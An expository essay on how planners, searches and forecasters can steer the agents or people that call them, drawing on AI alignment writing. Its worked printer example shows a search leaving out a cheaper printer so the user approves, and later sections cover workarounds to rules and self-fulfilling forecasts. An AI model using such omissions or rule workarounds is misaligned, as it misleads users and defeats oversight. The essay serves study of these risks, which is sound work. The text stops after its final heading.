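# How a planning subroutine can influence the policy or person that calls it

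## What planners, callers and reports are

Many computer systems split their work between a part that plans or predicts and a part that decides. The deciding part, which may also be a person, sends a question and uses the answer to choose its next step. Some AI programming assistants work this way. In an example from Vstorm's *Plan Mode*, the documentation of a small open-source tool, a user asks for a plan to add authentication (a login system) to an app. The main agent passes the request to a separate planner, which reads the code and writes a step-by-step plan without changing the app. If the plan recommends an outside login service, the main agent's next question will be about how to connect the app to that service, whereas a plan to store passwords in the app's own database would lead to a question about encryption. The planner's answer therefore influences the main agent by determining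 what it asks next.

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, has a similar planner. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a Plan subagent, a helper process that the main assistant starts for one job. The subagent can search a codebase but cannot write or edit files. It works in its own context window (the text that a language model can take in at one time), so its raw findings stay out of the main conversation. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each subagent starts without the conversation history and returns only the relevant results, so the main assistant receives little information about the work behind them.

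A *planner* is a process that receives a query, searches or computes, and returns a *report*, such as a plan, forecast, probability, ranking or summary. It takes no other action. The *caller* is the policy, program or person that sends the query, reads the report and decides what happens next. A *call* is one query and its report. Real planners only roughly fit these definitions. Vstorm's, for example, also asks clarifying questions and saves its plan to a file.

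A planner's *scoring criterion* is the measure by which a search ranks candidate reports or training rewards them. A *per-call objective* is a scoring criterion that counts only results credited to the present call. AI safety researchers often call a system with such an objective *myopic*. The researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *IID vs Myopia*, describes a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it has received.

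Demski's *Selection vs Control* separates two kinds of optimisation that map fairly closely onto planner and caller. A selection process, such as a search over possible plans, can try each option without changing how good the others are, and only its final output counts. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path, and each decision changes which options remain. Powerful controllers often contain a search. A chess program, for example, evaluates many moves before playing one, and every move it plays matters. Similarly, a planner inside a larger system doesn't affect the caller while it compares reports, but the caller will have read the report it returns before making the next query.

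### Three conditions

For a planner to return one report rather than another because of where that report takes the caller, three things have to be true:

1. The caller's later conduct depends on the content of the report.
2. The planner's search, or the training that shaped it, is sensitive to that dependence.
3. The scoring criterion comes out higher when the caller moves one way than when it moves another.

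A caller that fixed all its questions in advance and asked them regardless of the answers would fail the first condition. Hardly anyone would build one, since there is little point in asking for a plan and then ignoring it.

Sensitivity, the second condition, can arise in two ways. The search may contain a model of the caller and predict what the caller will do after reading each candidate report. Or training may produce sensitivity without any such model in the planner. The planner returns reports, callers react to them, and training adjusts the planner toward the kinds of report that preceded good results. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a timeline for this sort of causal sensitivity. A model acts at time t1, the action leads to some number of gold coins at t5, and at t6 that number affects how training adjusts the model. If a caller's decisions fall between t1 and t5, their effects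 also influence training.

The third condition has some formal backing from causal influence diagrams. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes these as graphs with nodes for a system's decisions, important variables in its environment and the utility that training optimises, connected by arrows that represent causal effects. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) shows that an agent can never gain utility by intervening on a variable from which no directed path leads to its utility. So if nothing the caller does after receiving the report can affect the planner's score, the planner gains nothing by steering the caller. If there is a path from report to conduct to score, an incentive is possible, but whether one exists depends on the numerical values involved.

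Carroll and colleagues note that a system may also fail to act on an incentive because of limited data, too little training, low capacity, or a training process that settles on a local optimum. They distinguish between removing an incentive and hiding it. A designer can remove an incentive by, for instance, restricting the system to actions that do not affect people. A designer can hide one by running the optimisation with an inaccurate causal model in which the system's outputs have no effect on parts of the user's state. In terms of the three conditions, removal breaks the chain from report to conduct to score. Hiding only makes the planner insensitive to that chain, so it works only as long as the planner stays insensitive.

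### Influence with and without an incentive

Any useful report influences its caller. That alone says nothing about why the planner returned it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, draw the line formally for systems that can change people's preferences. They compare a policy π with an inaction policy π_noop that always does nothing. Writing ξ for the sequence of reward functions a person has over time, π *influences* the person if

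P(ξ | π) ≠ P(ξ | π_noop).

An objective *gives an incentive* for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

The first definition also applies to planners if we replace ξ with the caller's later queries and inaction with a blank report. By that definition, the login planner influences its caller, and a dictionary influences the person who consults it.

The second definition is too broad for the present purpose. Any objective that rewards a good login plan has optimal reports that differ from a blank page, and they all change the next question. Under this definition, the objective would give an incentive for influence even if the score did not depend on the next question. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than earlier ones based on causal influence diagrams. The third condition follows those narrower definitions and requires the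 gain to come through the caller's conduct. A simple test is to hold that conduct fixed across all the candidate reports and see whether their ranking changes.

### Two calls

Suppose a planner can return one of two reports. Report A is worth 10 now and leads to a second query worth 2. Report B is worth 9 now and leads to a second query worth 8.

| | First call | Second call | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
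| Report A | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Report B | 9 | 8 | 17 |

A per-call objective favors report A, 10 to 9, but an objective summed over both calls favors report B, 17 to 12. If the caller's reaction were fixed, so that the second query was worth 5 after either report, the summed objective would favor A, 15 to 14. B won in the original case because of its effect on the next query.

Even a small weight on the second call can change the planner's choice. If the planner values the second call at a fraction *w* of the first, it picks A only while 10 + 2*w* > 9 + 8*w*, that is, while *w* is below one sixth. Demski uses such weights to describe myopia in general, with a function that states how much the *n*th decision should value the *i*th reward. What he calls absolute myopia puts all the weight on the present decision's reward. Exponential discounting gives later rewards steadily less weight. Episodic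 myopia counts every reward within the same episode, a bounded stretch of interaction, and none outside it. Under episodic myopia, the choice between A and B depends on whether the developer has put both calls in one episode.

B may be better or worse for the caller, depending on what the points measure. If they measure what the caller gains, B is better by 5, and the per-call planner has passed up that benefit. If they measure the caller's approval, B may be a plan with a gap, so the caller comes back with an easy question and gives the planner a high mark for answering it.

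Carroll and colleagues (2024) give one example in which a short planning horizon removes the incentive to influence someone, and another in which a long horizon does. In the first, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob initially dislikes it, but it also converts him, so each later exposure scores +100. The running total is −100, 0, +100, so a system that plans fewer than three steps ahead has nothing to gain from influencing him. The second example is clickbait, which raises engagement now but reduces the user's trust. A recommender that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one with a longer horizon accounts for the lost trust and avoids it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

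Absolute myopia rules out giving up reward on one call to collect more overall, which is the move from A to B. Demski also points out that it still allows a forecast that helps bring about the event it predicts, since the reward for that arrives on the same call.

### Calls credited and time horizon scored

A per-call objective can still depend on events long after the call. For example, the login planner's score could be the number of break-ins during the year after it delivers the plan, with fewer being better. The planner would return one report and receive one score. But during that year the caller will ask further questions and may or may not install security updates. This affects the number of break-ins, so a search that predicts the number well has to account for what the caller does. If report B's 17 points and report A's 12 measured the state of the app at the end of the year, the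 planner would pick B to maximize its score for that one call.

Two separate quantities are at work here: how many calls the score credits, and how far ahead it looks for outcomes.

| | Score fixed on delivery | Score fixed a year later |
|---|---|---|
| **One call credited** | A grader marks the plan. The caller's next question has no bearing on the mark. | Break-ins over the year decide the score, and the caller's conduct in between counts. |
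| **Several calls credited** | The marks add up, so it matters which questions come next. | The caller's conduct counts through the outcomes and through the later calls. |

The same distinction applies to training. Carlsmith defines the *incentivized episode* as the span of time after an action that training actively punishes a model for not optimising. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, that span cannot exceed six months, because no later consequence could have affected the model. A developer may also use "episode" for a natural unit such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user, which may not match the incentivized episode. The incentivized episode also doesn't limit how far ahead the resulting goals reach. Training that rewards gold coins collected within ten minutes could still produce a model that aims to maximise gold coins over all time.

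Carlsmith imagines a human supervisor who predicts at t2 how many coins an action will have produced by t5, and who rewards the model at t3 based on that prediction. If the predictions are perfect, the model receives the same adjustments as if the supervisor had waited until t5. Carlsmith leaves this kind of sensitivity to later results out of his definition. A company that trained a planner this way could finish scoring each call within minutes and still reward reports for what callers do over the following year.

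In a comment on *IID vs Myopia*, Hubinger bases the difference on the objective. He wants a myopic agent's objective to depend only on its output, not on the consequences of that output. He argues that an objective over states of the world too easily leads to full agency. Someone replied that one can convert any goal about the world into a goal about outputs by assigning each output its expected value. Hubinger agreed, and narrowed his proposal to functions of the output that do not depend on its consequences. The break-ins score fails that requirement even though it credits a single call.

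A score given when the report is delivered can meet this requirement, provided the scorer is independent of the caller. If the caller gives the score, scoring is part of the caller's own behavior, and a persuasive report can raise the score. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) present this as the open problem of how to ask a subsystem to do a task rather than to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". They describe a sub-agent whose only goal is to make money, which might suggest plans that appear only to make money but in fact destroy the world to make more of it.

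### What "manipulate" means

Carroll and colleagues (2023) find four ingredients in existing notions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Writers disagree about which are essential, and most of all about intent. Some definitions of manipulation between people require intent, while another account requires only that the manipulator have some aim and be reckless about how to reach it.

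Here, a planner *manipulates* its caller when all three conditions hold and it returns a report that it would not have returned if the caller's reaction had not affected the score. This does not require intent, because training can favour reports that steer callers even if the planner has no representation of a caller. *Intentional* manipulation is the narrower case in which the search predicts how the caller will react and selects the report on that basis. The 2023 paper defines intent similarly, as a reasoning or planning process about how a behaviour affects some objective.

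Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, keep intent in the definition of manipulation because it separates purposeful manipulation from incidental manipulation. They are more doubtful about covertness. A guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening, so covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but a poor test for it, and the definition used here omits it. Lawyers can deal with intent even where the machine has none. According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), they can impute it from the designers' or user's intentions, or from the product's purpose. They can also consider the system's foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does.

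If the definition of manipulation leaves out harm, a tutoring program that orders maths exercises by their effect on the pupil's beliefs counts as manipulating the pupil. Carroll and colleagues object to definitions this broad, since many AI systems are useful precisely because they influence people, and a person can consent to being taught. That is a good reason not to ban everything the word covers. But the broad definition is more useful for working out whether a planner's score depends on steering its caller. Whether the steering harms the caller needs a separate argument in each case.

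## A plan search called by a rule-following policy

Many rules for AI assistants limit what the assistant may do, such as rules that it must leave certain files alone or get permission before it spends money. Suppose an assistant reliably obeys its rules but gets its plans from a separate search. The search has no rules of its own and ranks plans by their predicted outcomes.

Say a user wants a new office printer, and the assistant's rule is "ask the user before any large purchase". The work goes like this:

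1. The assistant asks the search for a plan that ends with a suitable printer in the office.
2. The search generates candidate reports. Each one contains a list of printers to show the user, with a recommendation.
3. For each report, the search predicts what will happen. The assistant will show the user the list, the user will approve or refuse the recommended printer, and the assistant will buy it or not.
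4. The search returns the report with the best predicted outcome.
5. The assistant checks the plan against its rule. The plan includes a large purchase, so the assistant has to ask first.
6. The assistant shows the user the list and buys the printer if the user approves.

The rule first applies in step 5, after the search has chosen the list. It tests the assistant's acts, and every candidate list passes because each one leads the assistant to ask before it buys. Since the rule excludes no candidates, it doesn't change what the search returns.

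The rule also makes the user's opinion of the list affect its score. Because the assistant must ask before buying the printer, the purchase depends on the user's approval, and lists that get it score higher. If the assistant could buy the printer without asking, the outcome would not depend on what the user thought of the list.

### Two lists that both obey the rule

Suppose the search assigns a value of 10 to approval and 0 to refusal. One list shows every suitable printer, and the other leaves out a cheaper model that would make many users reconsider the recommended one.

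| Report | Chance of approval | Score | Does the assistant ask first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 40% | 4 | Yes |
| List without the cheaper option | 90% | 9 | Yes |

The search returns the shorter list. Every line of it may be true, and the assistant has followed its rule. But at least 50 of 100 users would give a different answer if they saw the longer list. The omission therefore determines those users' answers, even though the rule was meant to let them decide.

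Strictly speaking, the assistant is the caller, since it sends the query. The user's answer determines what the assistant does next, so a search that predicts that answer also predicts the assistant's next action. The example therefore meets all three conditions for steering.

A wider search makes the effect stronger. Suppose the approval rates of the lists the rule permits are spread evenly between 40% and 90%. A list picked at random is approved 65% of the time on average. The best of nine lists averages 85%, and the best of 99 averages 89.5%.

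The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* argues more generally that an AI trying to accomplish almost anything among people will do better if it is open to misleading them in some situations. Honesty often works best, but the AI can gain from the exceptions. Whether the printer list is an exception depends on what the score counts. If the user had a 10% chance of discovering the omission, and discovery reduced the search's score by more than 50 points through lost later purchases, the full list would score higher. If the objective covered only the current call, those later purchases wouldn't count and the shorter list would still score higher.

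### A search inside a controller

In the terms of Demski's *Selection vs Control*, the assistant is a controller with a selection process inside it. Rules of conduct suit a controller because it follows a single path and every action it takes actually happens. Only the search has both printer lists. It returns one to the assistant, which never sees the other.

Demski points out that a search does well if it picks options that have high value in its model of the world, while a controller does well if its actions have good results in the world itself. The 40% and 90% in the example come from the search's model. If real users usually noticed the missing printer and refused, the shorter list would be a poor plan despite its high score. A search that ranked printers only by speed and running cost, without predicting the user's answer, would gain nothing by leaving one out.

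However, training can make a search favor the shorter list even if the search doesn't predict anyone's reaction. This could happen by accident if a developer tuned the printer search on records of past purchases in which short lists were approved more often. Checking the program for a model of the user would not reveal the problem.

Demski and Garrabrant call the wider problem *subsystem alignment*, which means ensuring that the parts of an agent don't work at cross purposes. They give three reasons why anyone would build an agent whose parts conflict:

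- **Subgoals.** Large tasks need splitting up. A house-building agent might start a subsystem to deal with stairs, but stairs should matter to that subsystem only as part of a house.
- **Pointers.** A subsystem exists to make the problem smaller, so it can't carry the whole goal around with it. It works from a stand-in, and the stand-in can come apart from the goal.
- **Search.** When designers can't split a problem any further, they search a wide space of possible solutions. Some of the solutions may themselves be optimizing for something else.

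In the printer example, approval is the stand-in. The assistant's full task included leaving the decision to the user, but the search received only the part about getting a printer.

Demski and Garrabrant think that subsystem alignment may not be so hard for parts that people design in full, or for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly. A simple shopping search could fall into that group. They worry more about parts produced by a search or a training process, where nobody wrote down the goal.

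They also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. For example, one subsystem might try to form accurate beliefs while a second uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool it. They admit that real subsystems are seldom separate agents like this, but conclude that an agent shouldn't rely on outsmarting its own parts without a strong account of why it always can. An assistant that reads each printer list for signs of a trick is relying on its ability to outsmart one of its parts.

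### Tyre's prediction, and the part he withdrew

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI safety, predicted something close to this case. He expected AI agents to have a mixture of drives, some aimed at outcomes, such as a larger bank balance, and others resembling rules of conduct, such as checking with the owner before a big purchase. He predicted that the outcome-seeking drives would find ways around any rules that training had put in. For example, a superhumanly persuasive assistant would always ask permission, but given a thousand ways of asking, it would pick the one with the highest expected value to get the answer it needed.

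Tyre thought developers could do better by making the agent sincerely indifferent to whether the person says yes or no, or by giving it an active goal of serving that person's interests.

Almost three years later, he wrote that he no longer accepted the comment as it stood. He thought it raised a real issue but relied on the assumption that every rule must be either a dumb, static test or one more goal for the agent to maximize. He now saw options between these two. An agent can use its intelligence to judge whether a new strategy violates the spirit of a rule, and people can be committed to honesty without trying to maximize the total amount of their own honesty in the world. He thought this could hold at least around human levels of capability.

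His biggest remaining worry was that developers will train agents hard on simple objectives such as profit, and that this will distort the rules wherever the rules get in the way. He also worried that an agent's idea of honesty might have blind spots, so that the agent would accept strategies that any outsider would call flagrant violations. And he still did not know what it would mean for a superhumanly persuasive AI to defer to people when it could get them to choose anything.

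The last worry applies to the printer lists. If a search can find one list that gets a yes from the user and another that gets a no, the user's answer is weak evidence of what the user wanted. An agent that respected the spirit of the rule would have to know which list gives the user a fair choice, and the original rule doesn't specify which list that is.

Both versions of Tyre's view assume that the search predicts people well. If it predicts them poorly, the thousand ways of asking look about equally good, and choosing the top one makes little difference.

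### Agents that value both outcomes and conduct

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that an agent can care about how it acts as well as about the results. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021), he sketches an AI that gives each plan two scores, one for how well it fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and one for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI then combines the scores, perhaps in a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

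In the second idea, "remain in control" applies to the whole course of the plan, so no ranking of final states can capture it. A plan could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by taking power from people now and giving it back much later.

Byrnes's proposal puts the concern for conduct inside the search, whereas the printer assistant had it only outside. Suppose the search also rates each list out of 10 for how far it leaves the decision with the user, giving the full list 10 and the shorter one 2. Let *w* be the weight on this rating and 1 − *w* the weight on the outcome. The full list then scores 4 + 6*w* and the shorter one 9 − 7*w*, so the full list wins when *w* is above 5/13, or about 0.38.

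A weight that is large enough for one purchase may be too small for another. If approval were worth 100, the outcome scores would be 40 and 90, and *w* would have to exceed 0.86. A fixed weight therefore protects the user less as the stakes rise. Requiring a minimum score for control would avoid this, and Byrnes allows for something more complicated than an average.

A commenter on the essay raised a deeper objection, using an AI's off-switch. Suppose the AI most prefers histories in which nobody presses the switch but, if a person does press it, prefers turning off to staying on. The AI then has an incentive to manipulate the person into leaving the switch alone. People want the switch to work because they chose to press it, and that depends on what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Similarly, in the printer example, "The user said yes, and then the assistant bought it"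 is also true of the plan with the shorter list. Byrnes replied that the scoring could look at the whole history from outside and mark down any manipulation that people wouldn't endorse. That would cover the case if the search can recognize manipulation when it scores a plan.

Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), where he answers three arguments that advanced AI will end up caring only about outcomes:

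- **Agents that care only about outcomes will outcompete the rest.** Byrnes expects a single AI to become dominant, and thinks it could care enough about outcomes to get there while also caring about other things.
- **Inside one mind, concern for outcomes will squash concern for conduct.** He thinks this is probably wrong or at least overstated, though he is a bit uncertain. An AI optimizes what it wants to optimize, by methods it wants to use.
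- **Training selects for whatever gets the most reward, and in the limit that is the pure pursuit of reward.** He finds this one "real and scary" for the brain-like AI he expects, because developers usually reward outward behavior. He hopes that other kinds of reward can avoid it.

On the second argument, Byrnes complains that people picture concern for conduct as rules that the AI follows grudgingly while it looks for loopholes. He counters that someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend will put all their intelligence into being one. He argues only that this is possible, and still expects future AI to be badly misaligned unless researchers find new techniques.

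His reply works for the printer assistant only if the search shares the assistant's concern. The friend in his example does their own thinking. If the friend hired a party planner and paid them per guest, the friend's good intentions wouldn't determine what the planner wrote on the invitations. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* made a similar point about AIs that build successors. An AI that wants more human lives will build a successor that wants the same. But an AI that objects only to committing murder itself need not build a successor with that objection, and passing such rules on takes "extra machinery". Calling a search resembles building a small, temporary successor, so the search may not inherit "I must ask before buying", which is a rule about the assistant's own acts.

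### Whether the user's refusal counts as an obstacle

In an unfinished dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott, two writers on AI alignment, ask whether a capable system can pursue a goal using some methods but not others. Their main example is an AI that carries out a six-month machine learning project and could get more computing power by hacking into a server.

Mattmacdermott thinks such an AI might know how to hack the server without ever considering it as a plan, because an AI can have broad knowledge without using all of it to plan. Training can also affect which strategies an AI considers. An AI trained to favor a particular scientist's research style might overlook some effective strategies that another AI would pursue. On this view, a search trained on complete lists might never generate an incomplete one, even if the system had learned elsewhere that people approve short lists more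 often.

Gillen expects such limits to stop working. Original research constantly runs into new obstacles, so an AI that can do it must have learned general ways of overcoming them, including finding and filling gaps in its knowledge. After six months, the AI with the favored research style might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas and try to correct this. Gillen thinks the style would be more likely to last if it were part of the AI's goal, which fits Byrnes's picture of conduct as something the agent values.

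The two came closer to agreeing on one small case. Gillen accepted that training could teach a model to respond to a single word automatically, without its usual planning, but remained doubtful about longer behavior.

In the printer search, the question is whether the planner would treat the user's likely refusal as one more obstacle. Gillen's argument assumes research-level ability, so it applies less strongly to a simple shopping tool that has only compared prices than to a general planner that an assistant calls for every kind of task. The general planner will have handled many plans that depended on someone's agreement, and predicting that agreement is often a legitimate part of its job.

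There is also an argument that minds learn to keep their subprocesses in check. An agent that wants caffeine might start a subprocess to get coffee, then settle for tea when the coffee machine turns out to be broken. A subprocess that kept trying to get coffee would get in the agent's way. If such conflicts were frequent, the agent would be under pressure to learn general ways of managing its subprocesses. It could confine them, make them report on their own workings, give them blind spots or shut them down. Alternatively, it could start only subprocesses that value honesty and cooperation for their own sake, which would need less managing.

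This assumes that the agent experiences the clash as a problem. The coffee drinker notices when a subprocess gets them to go out to a café. The printer assistant ends up with a tidy list and a satisfied user, and if its developers reward it for completed purchases, it also benefits from leaving out the cheaper printer. It would come under pressure to manage the search only if someone later discovered that printer and the assistant's training reflected the complaint. Close management also has a drawback, since blocking a small part of what a subprocess can consider tends to block much more.

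### Applying the rules to reports

The most direct fix is to make the assistant's rules cover reports as well as acts. The assistant could reject any list that leaves out the cheapest suitable printer. The shorter list would then fail the check, and the search would have to return something else.

The search may then return something other than the full list. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes the general difficulty. If a designer adds a penalty to exclude the option a system's scoring favors, the next-best option may be the most similar one that escapes the penalty. The printer search could put the cheaper model at the bottom of the list, under a warning about slow delivery. If 80% of users still approved the recommended printer, that list would score 8, twice as much as the full list. A rule about the order of the list would lead to another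 workaround.

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a real case of this involving Eurisko, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that generated strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the organizers changed the rules and the program found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

A broader rule, such as "do not mislead the user", would cover all of these lists. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could learn such a rule from enough examples of specific restrictions, much as it might infer from other prohibitions that it shouldn't imprison small children. It also asks whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead, and leaves both questions open. Carlsmith admits in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with some long-term goals might find the nearest strategy that its other values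 permit.

Something also has to enforce a broad rule, and omissions are hard to detect. The assistant reads only the search's report, and a list of four printers doesn't show that there was a fifth. To catch the gap, the assistant would have to look for cheaper printers itself, repeating much of the search's work. If the search enforces the rule instead, it becomes an agent of Byrnes's kind, with concern for conduct built into its scoring. That avoids the duplicated work but depends on the search correctly judging what misleads people, which is where Tyre expected blind spots.

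A strict rule against omissions would make even honest reports less useful. People ask for a shortlist because they don't want to see every printer on the market, and the rule would force the search to include options that nobody needs. The search also loses 5 points by its own scoring each time it returns the full list, and as long as those points are available, a workaround can recover some of them.

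### Scoring plans as if the response were fixed

In the other repair, the designer removes those 5 points by leaving the user's real reaction out of the score, so the search gains nothing by winning approval.

Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes a design of this kind, which it calls a planning oracle. Write *U* for how good the outcome is and do(π₀) for the act of outputting a plan π₀. An ordinary agent picks the plan with the highest

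E[*U* | do(π₀)],

the expected value of *U* once the plan is out in the world. This includes the chance that people will ignore it, so the agent gains by making the plan persuasive. The planning oracle picks the plan with the highest

E[*U* | do(π₀), HumansObeyPlan],

which assumes that people carry the plan out. In the printer example, approval becomes certain whichever list the search returns. Both lists score 10, and the search has no reason to leave anything out.

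The change has to be in the scoring. Arbital points out that restricting an AI to text and treating its output as suggestions makes no difference by itself. If the AI still picks the output with the best predicted effects, writing text is how it acts, and the people who read the text are part of the environment it is optimizing.

The price is that the search stops taking account of which plans people will accept. Suppose it must choose between recommending two printers:

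| Recommendation | Value if bought | Chance of approval | Ordinary score | Score assuming approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive printer | 20 | 5% | 1 | 20 |
| Standard printer | 10 | 60% | 6 | 10 |

When the search assumes the user will approve, it recommends the expensive printer, which the user turns down 19 times out of 20. The assistant can partly correct for this by including the user's budget in the query. The search then considers only printers within the budget and doesn't need to predict the user's answer. But the assistant has to know the budget, and many reasons for refusing only become clear once someone sees the plan.

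Assuming full obedience is also risky when people might stop halfway. A plan that begins by selling the old printer looks fine if the user completes every step, but if the user then decides the new one is too expensive, the office has no printer.

The designer must also be careful about how the search assumes the user's approval, because the search could treat that approval as evidence about the world. If this user would agree to the expensive printer only after a large budget increase, the search would score the plan as though the budget had gone up. To avoid this, the search has to set the approval directly in its model and leave everything else unchanged. It also has to fix the right responses, since with only the first approval fixed, a plan could still score higher through the user's reactions to later questions.

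Once the right responses are fixed, the search's scoring no longer rewards plans for winning approval. But the people who read the plan still react to it, and if developers later train the search on which plans users approved, that training rewards winning approval again. Arbital describes a related failure: heavy training on rewards produces policies that plan toward outcomes internally, outside the part of the program the designers can see. Correcting the formula in the visible part would not restrain these policies.

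The two repairs work better together than alone. Under ordinary scoring, a rule that every list must include the cheapest suitable printer lowers the search's score by 5 points, and the search can recover most of them through workarounds. When the search assumes approval, both lists score 10, so the rule doesn't lower the score and only breaks the tie in favor of the full list. The assistant still has to find out for itself whether the user can afford the printer.

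## A forecaster that can choose among self-fulfilling answers

The printer search scored higher when it won the user's approval. A forecaster whose score depends only on accuracy can also raise that score by influencing people, because people act on forecasts and what they do can make a forecast more or less accurate.

Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine that answers questions about the future in ordinary language. After each outcome, training adjusts the machine toward the answer it should have given. The characters disagree about whether such a machine would end up manipulating the world, and they make different assumptions about how it works.

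Some questions have several answers that would each come true once people heard them, so the forecaster has to pick one somehow. To pick deliberately, it would have to work out what each answer would cause. It could then choose the most accurate answer without any goal beyond accuracy, but it would need a further goal to choose the answer that made its owner rich.

A mathematician doubts that the forecaster chooses at all. Its training compares past answers with past events and doesn't account for what new answers would cause. The answers might settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy without the forecaster having any goal, but they could also cycle or drift indefinitely.

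An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by improving on the current forecast. A trader can make money by foreseeing a surprise or by arranging one. If many prediction strategies compete inside the machine, training could reward a strategy whose answers cause surprising events that only it predicts. Selecting for accuracy would be enough to produce this result, even if no strategy aimed at it.

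The end of the story hints that part of the machine deliberately steers its own training, which does require a goal. Demski later wrote that he didn't confidently endorse any character's view, and that he partly meant the ending to suggest that nobody had got it right.

### A predictor that does not recognize itself

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the Predict-O-Matic wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered $100 for a clear account of how it could still go wrong. He called current learning algorithms "dualists", after the philosophical view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They treat data about themselves like any other data. An algorithm's model of the world may include an object called the Predict-O-Matic that makes good forecasts, but nothing identifies that object as the algorithm itself.

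If the machine tried to predict its own next answer, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on, so it would either never finish or settle for a rough approximation. Maxwell also argued that the machine can't take its answer into account before it has finished working it out. He compared it to a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued, then realizes that publishing this would make investors sell and so correct the price. The analyst can look for something else to write that would still be true after publication, but in Maxwell's view this check is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

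Hubinger replied that training favors simple models. A predictor that has learned about itself would store the same information twice, once in the part that makes predictions and once in its model of the world, and using one copy for both would be simpler. Maxwell answered that a learning algorithm does not automatically know how it works, and the two did not reach agreement.

Another commenter argued that a rough self-model could be enough. Suppose the machine models "the box on the desk", which is the machine itself, as always making whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks the box how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low probability would lead them to neglect the records and buy paper, and therefore paperclips. The machine predicts that the box will give a low probability and that this answer would prove correct, so it gives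 that answer. It does this without simulating itself in detail, and its rough self-model is accurate because it acts on it.

Lukas Finnveden, also in the comments, asked where the training data come from. He agreed that a machine trained on a fixed set of past questions and outcomes would probably remain a dualist, because its answers can't affect the data. But if it makes live forecasts during training and developers score them against what happens next, versions that account for their own influence will do better. Maxwell said that this was closer to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its actions, and wasn't the design he had in mind. Finnveden thought developers could set up this kind of training without noticing the difference.

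Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave a model in which the machine moves toward a self-fulfilling answer even though it remains a dualist, meaning that it assumes its predictions have no effect. There are two possible outcomes, A and B. When the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine tries to learn one fixed probability of A, and it makes each prediction by drawing an outcome at random according to its current beliefs.

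If it predicts B a fraction *f* of the time, B happens with frequency

*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*),

which is always more than *f* unless *f* is already 1. The machine sees B slightly more often than it predicted, raises its estimate, predicts B more often, and in the limit predicts nothing else.

How quickly this happens depends on how the machine learns. If it estimated the probability from only the latest batch of outcomes, the share of A would halve about every 69 batches. Kosoy's machine instead gives equal weight to all past outcomes. By a rough calculation, the number of rounds would then have to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ for the average share of A to halve, which is far too slow to matter. The result also depends on the machine drawing its predictions at random. If it always predicted the likelier outcome and started with A, it would keep predicting A and be right 99% of the time.

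Demski described a similar drift in ordinary use. A person often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to follow its answers. Their behavior becomes more regular, the machine learns the pattern, and the answers that work best as suggestions persist. This process produces a self-fulfilling answer even though neither the person nor the machine searches for one.

### Reaction functions and fixed points

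A *reaction function* *f* maps each probability *p* that a forecaster might report to the probability *f*(*p*) of the event if the caller received that report. A report *p* is a *fixed point* if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which means it is still correct after the caller receives it.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a forecast of 30% leads to a run with a probability of about 25%, and a forecast of 70% leads to one with a probability of about 72%. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% exactly match the probabilities they produce.

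According to EBSCO's *Self-fulfilling prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a false belief can prompt behavior that makes it true. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a correct public prediction can exist even when people react to it, contrary to earlier arguments that public predictions of social events must undermine themselves. For a single probability, the argument can be shown by plotting *f*(*p*) against *p*. The curve starts at or above 0 when *p* is 0 and ends at or below 1 when *p* is 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal line *f*(*p*) = *p*. It may meet the line several times, and the theorem doesn't determine which crossing to announce.

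In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning under the name *performative prediction*. They studied models whose use changes the data they are supposed to predict, and distinguished two kinds of solution. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error once its own influence is included. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. For probability forecasts, a stable report is a fixed point, but an optimal report often isn't.

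### Scoring a forecast about a startup

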